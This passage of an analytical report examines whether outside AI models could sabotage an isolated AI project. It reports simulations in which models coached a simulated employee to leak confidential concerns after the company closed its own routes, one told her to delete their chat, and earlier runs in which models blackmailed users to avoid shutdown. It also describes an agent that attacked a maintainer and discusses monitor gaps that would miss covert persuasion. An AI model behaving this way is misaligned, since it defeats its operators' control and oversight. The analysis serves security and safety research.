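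Anthropic claimed that catastrophic harm from use of its models outside the company was "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic reasoned that outside organisations probably use the models less and more cautiously. This gives a rival developer limited reassurance, because the comparison is with Anthropic's own very heavy use and "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

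Even so, the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which the testers had deliberately provided internet access. In all four incidents the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the testers could see what they could do.

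None of these incidents targeted a rival developer, but they affect the rating because Anthropic's argument depends on noticing when its models misbehave. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the tests that led to the July disclosure, and that Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium".

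The central claim in the August report is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check on them. Finding little misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little only if models cannot hide it well. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Anthropic's checks focus on a model's actions. Its internal monitors skipped steps in which a model used no software tools, on the assumption that these steps could not be dangerous. Mowshowitz objected that the monitors would presumably miss a model's attempts to persuade its user. Persuasion is the main remaining risk from a model outside an air gap.

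METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed both of Anthropic's assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a separate report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February assessment. METR had access to an unredacted version and found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

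Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were more critical in the second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

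Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Since Anthropic had reason to prefer a favourable review, the criticism is probably not exaggerated.

If METR is right, the low rating will become less reliable as models improve, unless safeguards and testing improve too. An isolated project meant to run for several years would have to plan for outside models more capable than the ones Anthropic assessed.

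## Can an AI model get employees to act for it?

AI models can change people's opinions and get them to do small things, such as sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus. The evidence that a model could get an employee to breach a duty is much weaker. It consists of a few episodes in which people became attached to a model, and simulations in which another AI played the employee. But a model may not need to persuade an employee to breach a duty, because an employee who trusts its advice can act for it unwittingly.

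### Changing opinions

Some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue by text with one of 19 models. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved the average rating by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

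The number of checkable factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

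Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models information about the person they were talking to, but this never added more than one point. An earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had seemed to show a larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. On the topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage even with them.

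In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. Once corrected, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the experiment cannot show that the facts helped. If tailoring adds as little as the larger study found, keeping personal details secret would do little to protect an isolated project's staff.

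Until recently it was unclear whether models persuade better than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. But its collection of studies ended in May 2025, and most of the models tested were already old by then.

Newer models have done better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with several groups of people, including elite debaters, and gave the people pay and the chance to win prizes for success. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance.

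| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

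Most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation fades within a year. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect. But the researchers suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it, and someone who uses a model at work may do so every day.

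### From opinions to actions

People may change their minds without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether persuasion led to action, using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

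The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The models changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

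Models can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. In the last experiment of the June 2026 study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

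The models in these experiments argued openly for a position, but a model that wanted to influence a rival's staff would presumably hide its purpose. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to that situation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the study's 10,101 participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

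In the finance version, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, while the model quietly favoured one. The model got more people than the cards did to switch to the fund it favoured and to stake a small bonus on their choice.

Akbulut and colleagues also gave the model the same covert goal under two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive, yet the two approaches were about equally effective. A monitor that checked only for manipulative language could therefore miss much of a model's influence.

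The results varied a lot between topics. In conversations about health supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results from India also differed from British and American ones in nearly every comparison. This variation makes it risky to apply any of these figures to AI researchers, whom none of the experiments studied.

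### Attachment to a model

In at least one case, an employee broke his company's rules after becoming convinced that its AI model deserved protection. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI unit, worked on LaMDA, a system for creating chatbots, and came to believe it was sentient. Google put him on leave on 6 June 2022 for discussing LaMDA with outsiders, according to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*. He also broke the company's confidentiality policies by publishing transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. The chatbot's messages in them express a fear of being shut down, which they compare to death, according to Thubron's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*.

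In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lodewick (2022) reports Lemoine's claim that, besides going public, he had introduced LaMDA to a lawyer after it asked him to find one. Google fired him in July. In a statement to Ars Technica and other outlets, the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had spent many months trying to clarify this with him.

The episode shows that conversations with a fairly early chatbot could help lead a knowledgeable employee to put a model's supposed interests above his employer's rules. It does not show that LaMDA planned this. Lemoine acted openly, on behalf of a model he worked on, and disclosed information without damaging anything. Someone who secretly sabotaged one company's research to benefit another company's model would have to go much further. Google also had plenty of warning, which an employer would probably not get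 from an insider who kept such beliefs private.

Attachment is more common among ordinary users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after they objected. OpenAI (2026) said some customers had asked for more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to other models. It announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February.

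By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), which describes the model's style as people-pleasing. Some of the remaining users were planning protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and others were trying to recreate the model for themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). The #keep4o movement called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

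Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first withdrawal. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to Free Press Journal. The sample covers only people who posted about the withdrawal, so it doesn't show how common such feelings are among users in general.

The campaign influenced OpenAI, which reversed its first decision. But the protesters were customers trying to keep a product they liked. They owed OpenAI no duty of secrecy, and protesting is legal. Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o organised any of it. For an isolated project, the main lesson is that some staff may be attached to an outside model without regarding this as a conflict of loyalty. Questions about foreign contacts or debts would not reveal this attachment.

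### A simulated employee who disclosed a safety concern

The closest example of a model getting an employee to breach a duty comes from simulations that Lynch and colleagues published in July 2026. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 was assisting a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic when it found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company planned to say its new model could resist a certain kind of attack with 150 examples, but an older test suggested that the model failed at 15.

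Claude first raised the problem with the head of evaluations, the team leader and the company's leadership. The leadership said they had reviewed the matter and were confident in the result, and Claude accepted this. After the new model's release, the head of evaluations suddenly resigned and the older test results disappeared. Claude then tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the message. It also had no permission to post in a channel shared with other AI companies.

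A junior researcher called Jenny could post in the channel. She was afraid of losing her job, but Claude gave her evidence and helped her prepare, and she eventually raised the issue there. Researchers at other companies then asked for a new test. Claude had got confidential concerns out of the company through Jenny after the company had closed its own routes.

This is limited evidence that an AI model can get employees to act for it. Another AI played Jenny, following the researchers' detailed script, so the simulation shows what Claude was willing to do but not whether a real employee would have gone along. Jenny also approached Claude several times on her own initiative. Claude warned her about career risks and legal complications, and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her job. Claude's concern was also legitimate, at least on the evidence it had. Many people would see Jenny as a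 whistleblower, and she might have refused to help with something she thought was wrong.

The script did not tell Claude to involve a colleague. The researchers had instructed the AI playing the employees never to suggest disclosure outside the company, so the idea came from Claude. However, they had let Claude see an outside channel and had closed off the alternatives one by one, which made Claude much more likely to turn to a colleague.

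It is unknown how often models behave like this. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to identify coaching, because it consists of many steps that each look reasonable. They counted only cases in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. This happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did it most often, in 3 of its 20 runs, while Opus 4.5 never did. The count would exclude a case like Jenny's, in which a person made the final disclosure, so the low figure is not evidence that coaching is rare.

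In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 sent Jenny technical documents and guidance. In a different run, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist directly and told Jenny to delete their conversation. But Opus 4.7 once refused to give her a record of what it had seen, on the grounds that this would be using her to continue a dispute it had promised to drop.

Models have also tried pressure instead of encouragement. In earlier simulations from the same line of research, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, although Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this. In a real incident, a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Threats are easier to recognise than helpful advice, and the target has a good reason to report them.

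### From paid volunteers to vetted staff

The persuasion experiments involved real people but required little of them, while Lynch and colleagues simulated a serious breach without a real employee. None of this work tested whether a model could get someone to break the rules at the risk of their career, and none of the episodes above shows a model turning an employee against an isolated project.

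A model's ability to shift opinions by 13 points does not show that it can recruit a saboteur. Signing a petition takes a minute, while someone who commits sabotage could lose their job and perhaps their freedom. The participants were paid for their attention, and most had no reason to be suspicious. Staff at an isolated project would presumably know that outsiders might try to influence them, and they would also have colleagues who could talk them out of sabotage.

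The petition results suggest that resentful employees might be easier to influence than contented ones. If models mainly move people who already agree, a model might only need to encourage an employee's existing motive, not create one. Human sabotage has also often followed a grievance at work. But the petition results are only an analogy, because supporting a petition is very different from resenting an employer.

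Averages are also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of turning any given employee and that 1,000 employees used it. If the cases were independent, the chance of turning at least one would be nearly 10%. But the model would have failed with almost everyone else, and any of them could report what it tried to do. A model that approached many people would be much more likely to get caught than one that approached a single person who seemed sympathetic.

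The strongest reason for concern is that a loyal insider can help an attacker unwittingly. The contractors at Natanz only had to do their normal work. An employee who asks an outside model for technical advice and takes a bad answer back to an isolated project would be in a similar position.

The finance experiment is the most relevant evidence because participants took advice from a model without knowing that it favoured one answer. Participants also had difficulty noticing false claims in the other experiments. However, they were members of the public making choices about unfamiliar funds and policies. An engineer can often test advice before relying on it, and a model outside the air gap may not know enough about the project to give advice that is both harmful and convincing. Testing is a weaker safeguard for advice about which line of research to pursue, because a team may need months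 to find out that it chose badly, and even then it may have no reason to blame the model.

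## How do AI developers compare with the sites that were breached?

Leading AI companies are less isolated than Natanz or the US military's classified networks were, although some have started disconnecting parts of their systems from the internet. A fully isolated AI project would still share some of the breached sites' problems, because it would depend on many suppliers and its staff would be used to things going wrong. But AI research changes much faster than a centrifuge plant, and a model outside the air gap would rarely get feedback on whether its influence had worked.

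### Security at the leading companies

AI companies rarely say which of RAND's security levels they have reached, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers had just finished SL2 or were getting to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with these companies, and so knows more about them than most outsiders, but this was an informal judgement.

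Later in 2025, Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that it was impossible to place each company at an exact security level. They noted that Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2". In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on protected systems. It also limits how fast data can leave, but it enforces the limit through its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

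SL3 does not cover attacks by states, so even a company that fully met it would not be ready for operations like Stuxnet or the theft of secrets from Los Alamos.

Several known lapses make the estimates plausible. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model and exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The following month, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to a limited group. These lapses were leaks or intrusions, not sabotage, and none involved an isolated network.

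### Steps towards isolation

The most direct reports of isolated AI development concern OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and blocked internet access from internal systems by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a Financial Times report, said that OpenAI had also introduced "information tenting", under which only staff cleared for a project may discuss it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* made the strongest claim, that OpenAI now developed sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments.

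That isolation probably did not cover all of OpenAI's training. After a series of incidents, the company said in October 2026 that it would stop giving its frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Models already behind an air gap would not have had that access. The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The change restricts what a model can reach during training, but does not by itself isolate the people and computers around it.

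OpenAI has also promised to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and to invest in defences against insiders and compromised suppliers. Outsiders cannot easily check how well it keeps these promises.

In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a small "mock secure research environment" to find out how much extreme security would slow its work. The plan, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and physical security. In May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

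By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running real types of work in them to measure the lost productivity, but its update that month gave no figure for the loss. It had given physical security little attention. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, but did not say that it would train them there.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues describe the aim as "optionality", meaning that a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The task force could therefore succeed even if no company is isolated in 2029. It focuses on preparations that take years, such as special buildings and chips with new security features.

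Even this schedule may be too slow. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. Thiergart argues that automated research would give rivals much more reason to sabotage each other, since a project that lost even a few weeks might never catch up. If these predictions are right, the incentive for sabotage will grow before strong isolation is available.

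A government, or a company that says little about its security, could already be training advanced models behind an air gap. It would have good reason not to announce the project, so published reports are a poor guide to how common air-gapped development is.

### Finished models on classified networks

Pistillo and colleagues report that the Pentagon already runs commercial AI models on its Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle classified data. The Pentagon is in a dispute with Anthropic and is therefore replacing its models with other companies'. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He expected the rest to follow by the end of that month.

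These deployments show that a finished model can be useful on a closed network, but they are much weaker evidence that a company could develop a frontier model there. Staff can carry in a finished model, test it and leave it unchanged until the next version arrives. Developers have to run many experiments, bring in new data and software, and change their plans when results disappoint.

Pistillo and colleagues add that defence data has reportedly been used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning is closer to development, but it needs far less data and computing power than training a frontier model from scratch.

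Government approval can also be slow. The Pentagon spent months on security tests before it allowed ChatGPT even for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A military office can wait that long for a new assistant, but a research team that waited months for each outside program would have trouble keeping up with its competitors.

### Natanz, the military networks and AI developers

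The table compares AI developers with the two best-documented isolated networks that outside software entered.

| Feature | Natanz | US classified networks, 2008 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Air-gapped control systems | Minimal links to the internet, but staff moved files on thumb drives | Mostly connected, with some isolated systems |
| Contractors | Small engineering firms serviced the controls | Contractors worked alongside soldiers and officials | Chip makers, data-centre operators, software and data suppliers |
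| Material brought in | Parts, software, contractors' laptops and USB sticks | Combat imagery and reports | Very large amounts of data, plus software and chips |
| Vetting | Iran rejected at least one suspicious company | Government security clearances | Company checks, with many staff from abroad |
| Telling sabotage from ordinary failure | Hard, because centrifuges often broke | Unclear, because investigators reported no sabotage | Hard, because experiments often fail |

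An isolated AI project would probably resemble Natanz more than the military networks. The networks mainly carried information between people who could judge whether a report made sense. Natanz and an AI project both make something through a long technical process in which a fault at any point can spoil the result.

Staff turnover is also worth comparing, but few public figures exist. AI companies compete hard for one another's engineers, as the offer that tempted Linwei Ding away from Google illustrates. People at Los Alamos lived on the site and could not simply move to a rival laboratory.

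### Where an AI project would resemble the breached sites

Like Natanz, an AI developer depends on outside firms. Thiergart thinks the United States doesn't have time to bring production of all the necessary components home before security becomes urgent. Developers also use much of the same free software. Delaney and Acharya point out that every company benefits when somebody fixes a flaw in it, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the others.

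Outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026, and contractors also brought the later versions of Stuxnet into Natanz. In both cases, an organisation trusted a firm that it did not fully control. The comparison is limited because Mythos Preview was not air-gapped and its outside users wanted to try the model, not damage it.

AI developers bring in far more material than Natanz did. Guards could have listed every laptop and spare part that entered the plant, but no team could read all the text used to train a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that automatic screening still fails against sophisticated attackers.

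The amount of data also makes activity inside an AI data centre harder to monitor. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that methods used in ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of traffic. Shutting systems down to investigate is also expensive, because the chips stand idle. An AI company in the middle of a training run would probably be more reluctant to take machines offline than the US military was in 2008.

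Vetting would be difficult for different reasons. An American background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). By some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and American investigators may be unable to check their histories fully. Thiergart argues that developers could not replace their foreign staff, and should value anyone who is willing to join and can pass new kinds of checks.

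The Manhattan Project shows that even government vetting can miss spies. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI checked nearly 129,000 people at the project's peak, and staff at Los Alamos had to report contacts outside their usual circles. Fuchs and at least two others still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. A company that cannot check people as thoroughly should not expect to do better, although it may have far fewer people to check.

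Failure is normal in AI research, as it was in the centrifuge halls. Researchers try ideas without knowing whether they will work, and most teams expect many to fail. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage of an AI project could be very hard to detect and might show up only as gradual underperformance and wasted resources.

In one respect, AI researchers would find it harder to detect sabotage than the engineers at Natanz did. The engineers knew roughly how much enriched uranium the plant should produce, so they could at least measure a shortfall. Nobody knows in advance what a new experiment should find, so a disappointing result may be correct.

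But researchers can repeat an experiment more easily than engineers can rebuild a broken centrifuge. If a second team runs the same code on other machines and gets a different result, the developer has reason to investigate. Developers are also building tools that check for tampering directly. Anthropic has built a prototype that tests whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, and in the process it began attaching digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. This is encouraging evidence that a company can notice small irregularities, but the tool cannot check whether researchers chose the right experiment.

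### Where the comparison breaks down

Stuxnet's makers could study a target that changed little for years, whereas AI development changes quickly. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes "every month", and perhaps every week. An outside model's knowledge of a rival's work could therefore be out of date before it became useful.

This protection is incomplete, because some parts of AI development change slowly. A data centre keeps its chips for years, and competing companies use many of the same programs. Delaney and Acharya also see the constant revision of unreleased models as a danger, since they expect saboteurs to be most interested in models at that stage. Rapid change makes precise sabotage harder to plan but doesn't help staff notice that something is wrong.

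The attackers at Natanz also reportedly had help from Dutch intelligence officers in recruiting someone who could enter the plant. A misaligned model acting alone would have no such help and would depend on whichever employees happened to consult it. A model directed by a state might have such help, but the state's officers would then carry out much of the operation, as officers did at Natanz.

Feedback is another large difference. Stuxnet's makers could learn from the data the worm sent back and from inspectors' reports on Natanz, but a model outside an air gap would have only the information staff gave it. An employee's follow-up questions would give it some clues, so the size of the difference depends partly on how freely staff talk about their work.

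The company that provides a model may also notice misuse. Anthropic plans to have a system by January 2027 that automatically investigates suspicious patterns across many users and conversations. Stuxnet's makers did not have to run their program on another company's computers, where that company's staff could have examined it.

This safeguard has several weaknesses. Anthropic's system will at first cover only possible cyberattacks, and only on some of its products. It will look for people who misuse a model, but a misaligned model might mislead a user who had done nothing suspicious. Anthropic also promises many customers that it will not retain their data, and has acknowledged that extending this promise to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. A provider that wanted to harm a rival would also have no reason to report what it saw.

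Together these differences make it unlikely that an outside model could repeat Stuxnet's precise, long-running interference. They protect less against imprecise harm, such as a team following poor advice, because causing it would not require detailed knowledge of the project or feedback on whether it had worked.

### Could researchers work behind an air gap?

Many specialists doubt that an AI company could isolate its research and remain competitive. Delaney and Acharya write that air-gapped networks could slow development, put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture, and let a less careful company get ahead. Thiergart believes that the strict compartmentation typical of American secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University,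 told AI Frontiers that engineers sent to rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead.

Some evidence supports these predictions. City AM reported that OpenAI's information tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. But these problems came from compartmentation, which a company can impose with or without an air gap. Los Alamos, by contrast, had a fenced site but allowed fairly open discussion among the scientists inside.

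A US official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained about being unable to build agents or connect the Pentagon's AI platform to an email inbox, so much of the difference came from limited tools rather than isolation itself. The figure is also one person's estimate about office work, so it is weak evidence of how much productivity an AI researcher would lose on an isolated system.

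Nevo, who led RAND's study, thinks critics exaggerate how many people would have to work in isolation. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, and that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He accepted that most of those affected would be unhappy.

This is a good answer if the aim is to prevent the theft of weights. It is less convincing for sabotage, since researchers who never touch the weights still write the code and choose the experiments. Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network that would contain the development, training and internal use of models, which would affect many more people. Staff could work from remote offices, including in San Francisco, which partly answers the objection about the desert. But the design would restrict how data moves between sites, and Thiergart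 and colleagues warn that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several data centres.

People with practical experience of secure networks disagree as well. One software developer who spent about six years in an air-gapped network argued in an online discussion that the work is annoying but perfectly possible. The developer recalled that people in the Israeli military kept such a network's secrets because they understood why it mattered. Another person with a formal security background predicted that AI companies would never accept the isolation RAND describes, even though they need it. These are individual recollections, and soldiers cannot leave for a better-paid job at a competitor as easily as AI engineers can.

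The developer's most useful argument is that a company should start early, so that it can let people work from home at first, try out a secure office nearer to where they live, and fix problems one at a time. If it waits for an emergency, it will probably just ban home working. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly recommends asking staff what they would need from a more secure workplace, and starting with unreleased models before extending the rules to everyone.

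Working in isolation may be harder today than it was a few years ago, because programmers now rely on AI tools that run on other companies' computers. An isolated project would have to persuade each supplier to install its product inside the network, or do without it. AI developers have an advantage because they can run their own models inside the network. Anthropic's plan to put models in isolated environments would be a step toward this.

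No one has published measurements of how much isolation would slow research, so it is unknown whether the slowdown would be a tenth or a half. The existing evidence suggests that isolation would be burdensome but possible, and that companies will probably begin by isolating a few systems and the people who work on them. Most researchers could then continue to use outside models at work. The isolated staff would still go home in the evening, and if their tools at work were much worse, they would have more reason to take their questions to an outside model.

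## Which personnel controls would AI developers need?

AI developers would need to vet people before hiring them, keep checking them afterwards, limit what each person can access, and require two people for the most sensitive actions. They would also need to monitor staff, withdraw access when people leave, and give employees a safe way to report approaches and grievances. Governments have long used such controls, and the draft SL5 standard adapts many of them for AI companies. Most of them work better against people who knowingly do harm than against an employee who brings in bad advice in good faith.

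### Vetting before hire

Vetting helps keep out applicants who already intend harm and those whom an outsider could easily bribe or blackmail. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the AI security field. Such checks would miss large debts or contact with a foreign intelligence service. For a US security clearance, investigators also look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and some applicants take a polygraph test.

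Even thorough vetting assesses people only as they are when they apply. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) draws on decades of research at PERSEREC, a US defence centre that studies personnel security. It reports that, of more than 200 convicted American spies, only Ana Montes seems to have entered government employment meaning to do harm. The others developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties later, so their initial vetting was probably correct.

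This shows that a clean record at hiring is weak evidence about what someone will do ten years later. Vetting may still be useful, because any would-be spies it turned away are missing from the list of convicted spies.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what the field should do first. Government-supported background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group and does not measure how much harm vetting prevents.

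The agenda describes two ways governments could help. They could extend the national clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, which would also let those staff receive classified warnings about threats to their company. Or they could use only parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Nevo wants two US agencies, CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, to develop a screening process that does not slow hiring too much. He accepts that this may require exemptions from employment law and points to the rules of the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

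### Five sensitivity levels in the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. US agencies already do something similar, setting the depth of vetting by how much damage a person in the position could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

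Staff at every level fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, the SF-86. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with a new check every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
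| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also give notice of travel and accept dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months | Also follow special rules for custodians of weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the level. At the two lowest levels, the company runs periodic criminal record checks and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely monitors how people use the restricted systems.

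The draft allows only people at SenL-5 to enter the protected areas without an escort, and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair staff and SenL-4 employees, needs an SenL-5 escort, and the company logs what they do. An escort would have hindered a recruited agent at Natanz, but might not have stopped the contractors who brought in the later versions of Stuxnet, because an escort can watch someone connect a laptop without knowing that it is infected.

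Taken literally, the escort rule would also be hard to follow. The draft places all equipment and workplaces with access to the isolated network inside the protected areas, so every researcher who used the network would need either a constant escort or the level meant for custodians of weights.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the five levels as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doubt that they are strong enough. The first open question in their draft is whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or whether developers need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens.

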